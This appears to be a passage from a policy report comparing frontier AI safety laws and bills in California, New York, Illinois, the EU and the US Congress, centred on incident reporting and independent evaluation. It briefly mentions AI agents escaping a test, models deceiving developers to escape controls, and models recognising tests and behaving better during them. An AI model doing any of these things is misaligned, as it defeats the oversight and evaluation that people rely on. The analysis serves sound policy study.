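The laws combine three duties that people often confuse. A duty to publish requires a company to tell the public something, such as how it decides whether a model is safe to release. A duty to report requires it to tell an authority, usually in confidence. A duty to undergo examination requires it to let an outsider check. Suppose a company's agents escape from a test and the company honestly but wrongly concludes that they did no damage. If it publishes that conclusion and reports it on time, the public and the authority would probably believe it, but an outsider with access to the logs might notice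 the mistake.

### California's two attempts

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused severe harm.

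OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, including a limit on the state's power to penalise companies before harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than the risks of their uses.

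After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for a policy framework, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

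SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

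The final law dropped the yearly audit requirement. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they approach using outside assessors, and state in their transparency reports how far outsiders were involved. A company could probably comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved.

SB 53's duty to report incidents also has a large gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it on that ground. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if doing so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

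Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with evaluators directly, but neither would have required developers to hire one, and neither had become law by the end of that year. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers who chose certification some protection in injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and allowed the public to report their misconduct.

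### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and legislators later amended it to resemble SB 53 more closely. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

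Illinois copied much of this in SB 315. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)). The important difference is that developers must retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

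Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's law as requiring "safety audits of frontier AI models", which may lead readers to expect more than a compliance audit provides. For example, a company might promise in its framework to ask a model 50 questions about biological weapons before each release. The auditor can confirm that staff asked all 50 and that a manager signed the form. The company would pass even if the questions were too easy to reveal anything, because it followed its framework.

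Still, a compliance audit would catch some of the failures described earlier, such as late tests or a safeguard that a company had quietly switched off.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, companies have had to evaluate such models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

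The Act lets companies carry out these evaluations themselves. The Commission can also evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do it, but only in certain circumstances, such as when the information the company provides isn't enough.

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show its compliance in another way.

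Under that chapter, signatories have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test a model's systemic risks. A company doesn't need independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to search. The exception for failed searches is sensible, but it could become common because there are so few evaluators. Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release.

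The Code therefore comes closer than any American law to requiring outsiders to test the model itself, but it binds only companies that chose to sign it.

### Which laws require an outsider

| Law | Developers covered | Publish? | Report incidents? | Outside examination? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | Yes | Within 15 days | No, only disclosure of any outside role | $1 million per violation |
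| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Yes | Within 72 hours | **Yes:** yearly compliance audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Little about safety | Yes, without undue delay | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
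| EU Code of Practice, optional | Signatories | Summaries, where needed | Within 2 to 15 days, by severity | **Yes,** with two exceptions | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
| California SB 813, 2025 bill | Volunteers | No | No | Optional certification | – |
| California AB 1405, 2025 bill | AI auditors | No | No | No, but auditors must register | – |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, bill as introduced | Above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Yes | Within 72 hours | **Yes:** yearly compliance audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order; otherwise $1 million per violation per day |

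The maximum fines differ widely. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, an ordinary violation that lasted 90 days could cost it $90 million. State fines as small as California's work mainly by embarrassing companies, although a company that breaks several rules could be fined more than once.

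Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce SB 315, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. If a company turned away an evaluator, the evaluator couldn't sue under the act.

### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar protections, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's internal reporting duties as stronger. The RAISE Act has no such protections of its own. The EU's general whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act.

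SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to a list of recipients that doesn't include outside evaluators. An OpenAI researcher who told METR about a danger would therefore get little protection from the law, even though METR might understand the problem better than a state official. Other laws might protect the researcher, but legislators who want evaluators to hear from staff could add evaluators to the list.

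### A safety framework written for regulators

Voluntary practice shaped these laws. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks when California's SB 53 required large developers to have one. These commitments are now partly binding, because a company that breaks its own framework can be fined in California.

The laws have also changed what companies write. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's Code. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Safety staff can propose changes to the newer Frontier Governance Framework, but the legal department oversees the process and decides which changes are necessary.

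In some respects the law made OpenAI's public policy broader. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks, but the EU's Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so the governance framework includes it. OpenAI defines three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it describes its approach as exploratory. It thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing beforehand.

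The document also firmly commits OpenAI not to deploy a model while its remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, to review the framework every 12 months, and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. California could in principle penalise OpenAI for breaking these commitments, though OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

The document is much less firm about outsiders. It says OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which may include independent evaluators. SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer "may", which is hard to violate. OpenAI has used outside testers for years, so it does more than the document promises. The EU's Code calls for more than "may", but the document is only OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the Code, and the company may have told the Commission more.

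### What the companies asked for

Companies disagreed about SB 53 as well. In *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Shen and Lim describe Anthropic as an early supporter that would have preferred a consistent federal approach. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they met similar federal or European ones. This would have spared companies duplicate work but left California dependent on how well other governments enforced their rules.

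The two companies were closer in 2026. Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said both helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. In July, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states with matching laws could set a national standard before Congress does. Kern expects companies that helped write those laws to put up less resistance to federal bills modelled on them.

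Some of the industry's money, however, went to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigned against strict state AI laws. Most of its funding came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the committee's main target for 2026 was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, who was running for Congress. Brockman's donations were personal, but they went toward a campaign against the author of a law that OpenAI had helped shape. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

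Both companies have since asked for national rules. Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety regulation. In an earlier plan, OpenAI wanted a lasting US framework and a stronger CAISI that could evaluate frontier systems. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write detailed criteria for third parties to use when checking whether companies meet international standards.

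Anthropic's proposals are more specific than OpenAI's about what should happen after a bad result. Amodei proposed in his June essay that the government be able to block a release, and his November outline adds embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves its successors. OpenAI has emphasized uniform standards and government expertise more. The difference matters most when an evaluator finds something alarming, because a company can fail to meet a standard and still release the model. Amodei also opposes most federal preemption of state laws, which a company mainly interested in uniform rules would be more likely to accept.

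### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each tier of developer has all the duties of the tiers below it:

- All frontier developers publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
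- Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million, also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
- Very large developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, also hire an independent verification organisation, or IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department.

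The IVO would make up for the main weakness of compliance audits. A compliance auditor would confirm that the company had asked its 50 questions, while the IVO would consider whether those questions were good enough. It would also assess models that the company uses only internally.

The bill defines loss of control more broadly than California does. Companies would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the requirement would probably cover the Hugging Face attack.

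The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also address several complaints about the voluntary arrangements. IVOs would have a right of access to systems, staff and unredacted records. At least every six months, they would report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't remove anything before officials saw it. Each report would have to describe any material limits on the IVO's access.

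The independence rules are stricter for IVOs than for compliance auditors. An auditor can take a fee as long as it doesn't depend on the result, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture sells services built on Claude, but it might still pass that test if "financial interest" means owning shares. It would find it much harder to show the "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" that the bill requires of IVOs. IVOs would also have a strong reason to be tough, because an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the company didn't make.

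The bill's definition of acceptable protection is more doubtful, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the bill would accept the risk. Most people would want much more caution, and companies tend to overestimate benefits.

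An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order or up to 90 days under a final order. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

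If the bill became law in early 2027, compliance audits would start in early 2028, around the same time as in Illinois. IVO assessments would probably start in mid-2028 at the earliest, because the department would first have to write licensing rules, and companies would then have a year to hire a licensed organisation.

### The state of federal legislation in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

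Trahan was already rewriting the bill, and on 19 November she outlined a version with more independent verification and a power to make developers correct inadequate safeguards. Politico reported that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). She hadn't released the full text by the end of November.

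Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That helps Trahan, but Trump could veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so she would still need many Republican votes.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a government testing programme before deploying advanced models. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies hold federal charters that expire every ten years and that high-risk systems be tested in isolated government facilities.

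Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill probably wouldn't cover a similar attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies don't offer to others. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

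At a panel on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, expected Congress to pass something but wasn't sure how comprehensive it would be.

### Attempts to override state laws

Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and he threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband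 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these steps is a statute. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois therefore remained in place in December.

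Political pressure still had some effect. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53. The White House told the state senate in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to try again. Connecticut's governor, however, signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

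The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft by the same two sponsors that would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act is narrower, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

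Her November outline would instead make federal law a floor, so stronger state laws would remain in force. This would protect the Illinois audits even if Congress later weakened the federal ones. Companies would still face some differences between states, and courts might have to decide which of two laws is more protective, for example when a state requires faster incident reports than federal law does but no audits.

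### The case for compulsory evaluation

A law can require evaluation at companies that don't want it. By the end of 2026, Meta, xAI and other developers had promised much less than Anthropic, and a voluntary system can do little to change that. A law also stops companies from sending evaluators away when their findings become inconvenient, and it removes the competitive disadvantage of accepting evaluation before their competitors do.

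Laws requiring evaluation and disclosure have fairly broad support. Representative Sam Liccardo said both the large developers and safety advocates were open to disclosure and third-party audits. A manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for these laws, argues in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that a federal statute would give companies clarity.

### Objections to compulsory evaluation

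Schruers says legislators first need to define what an AI audit would measure and which standards it would use, and suggests drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The lack of such definitions is a serious problem for rules that make a release depend on a test, since models can recognise tests and behave better during them. If a law names a particular test, companies may also train their models to pass it long after it has stopped being useful. The problem matters less for compliance audits, because an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises without a perfect test of the model. The FRONTIER Act tries to address the problem by having each IVO propose its own methods and keep them up to date.

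Schruers also worries that inconsistent state laws will be especially expensive for small businesses. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers AI laws in general, most of which don't concern frontier models. The frontier laws mostly don't apply to small companies. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, the threshold for California's main duties.

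Thresholds can also leave out dangerous companies, which may prove a more serious problem. In findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature warns that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this could require more legislation. Training a model of a given ability takes less compute over time, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations might eventually be able to do what worries legislators today. The FRONTIER Act allows officials to raise its thresholds but not to lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to a company that falls below them.

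Large companies might also capture the system. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the laws that govern them, and they know more about evaluation than most legislators. They could steer the rules towards tests they already run or evaluators they already work with. Their involvement doesn't make a law bad, and Illinois still passed its audit requirement. But Illinois developers will hire their own auditors, and Fiefia says Utah legislators are still considering how to prevent the conflicts of interest this creates. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would help, as would its yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. Very large developers would still choose among licensed IVOs, so they could look for the most lenient one.
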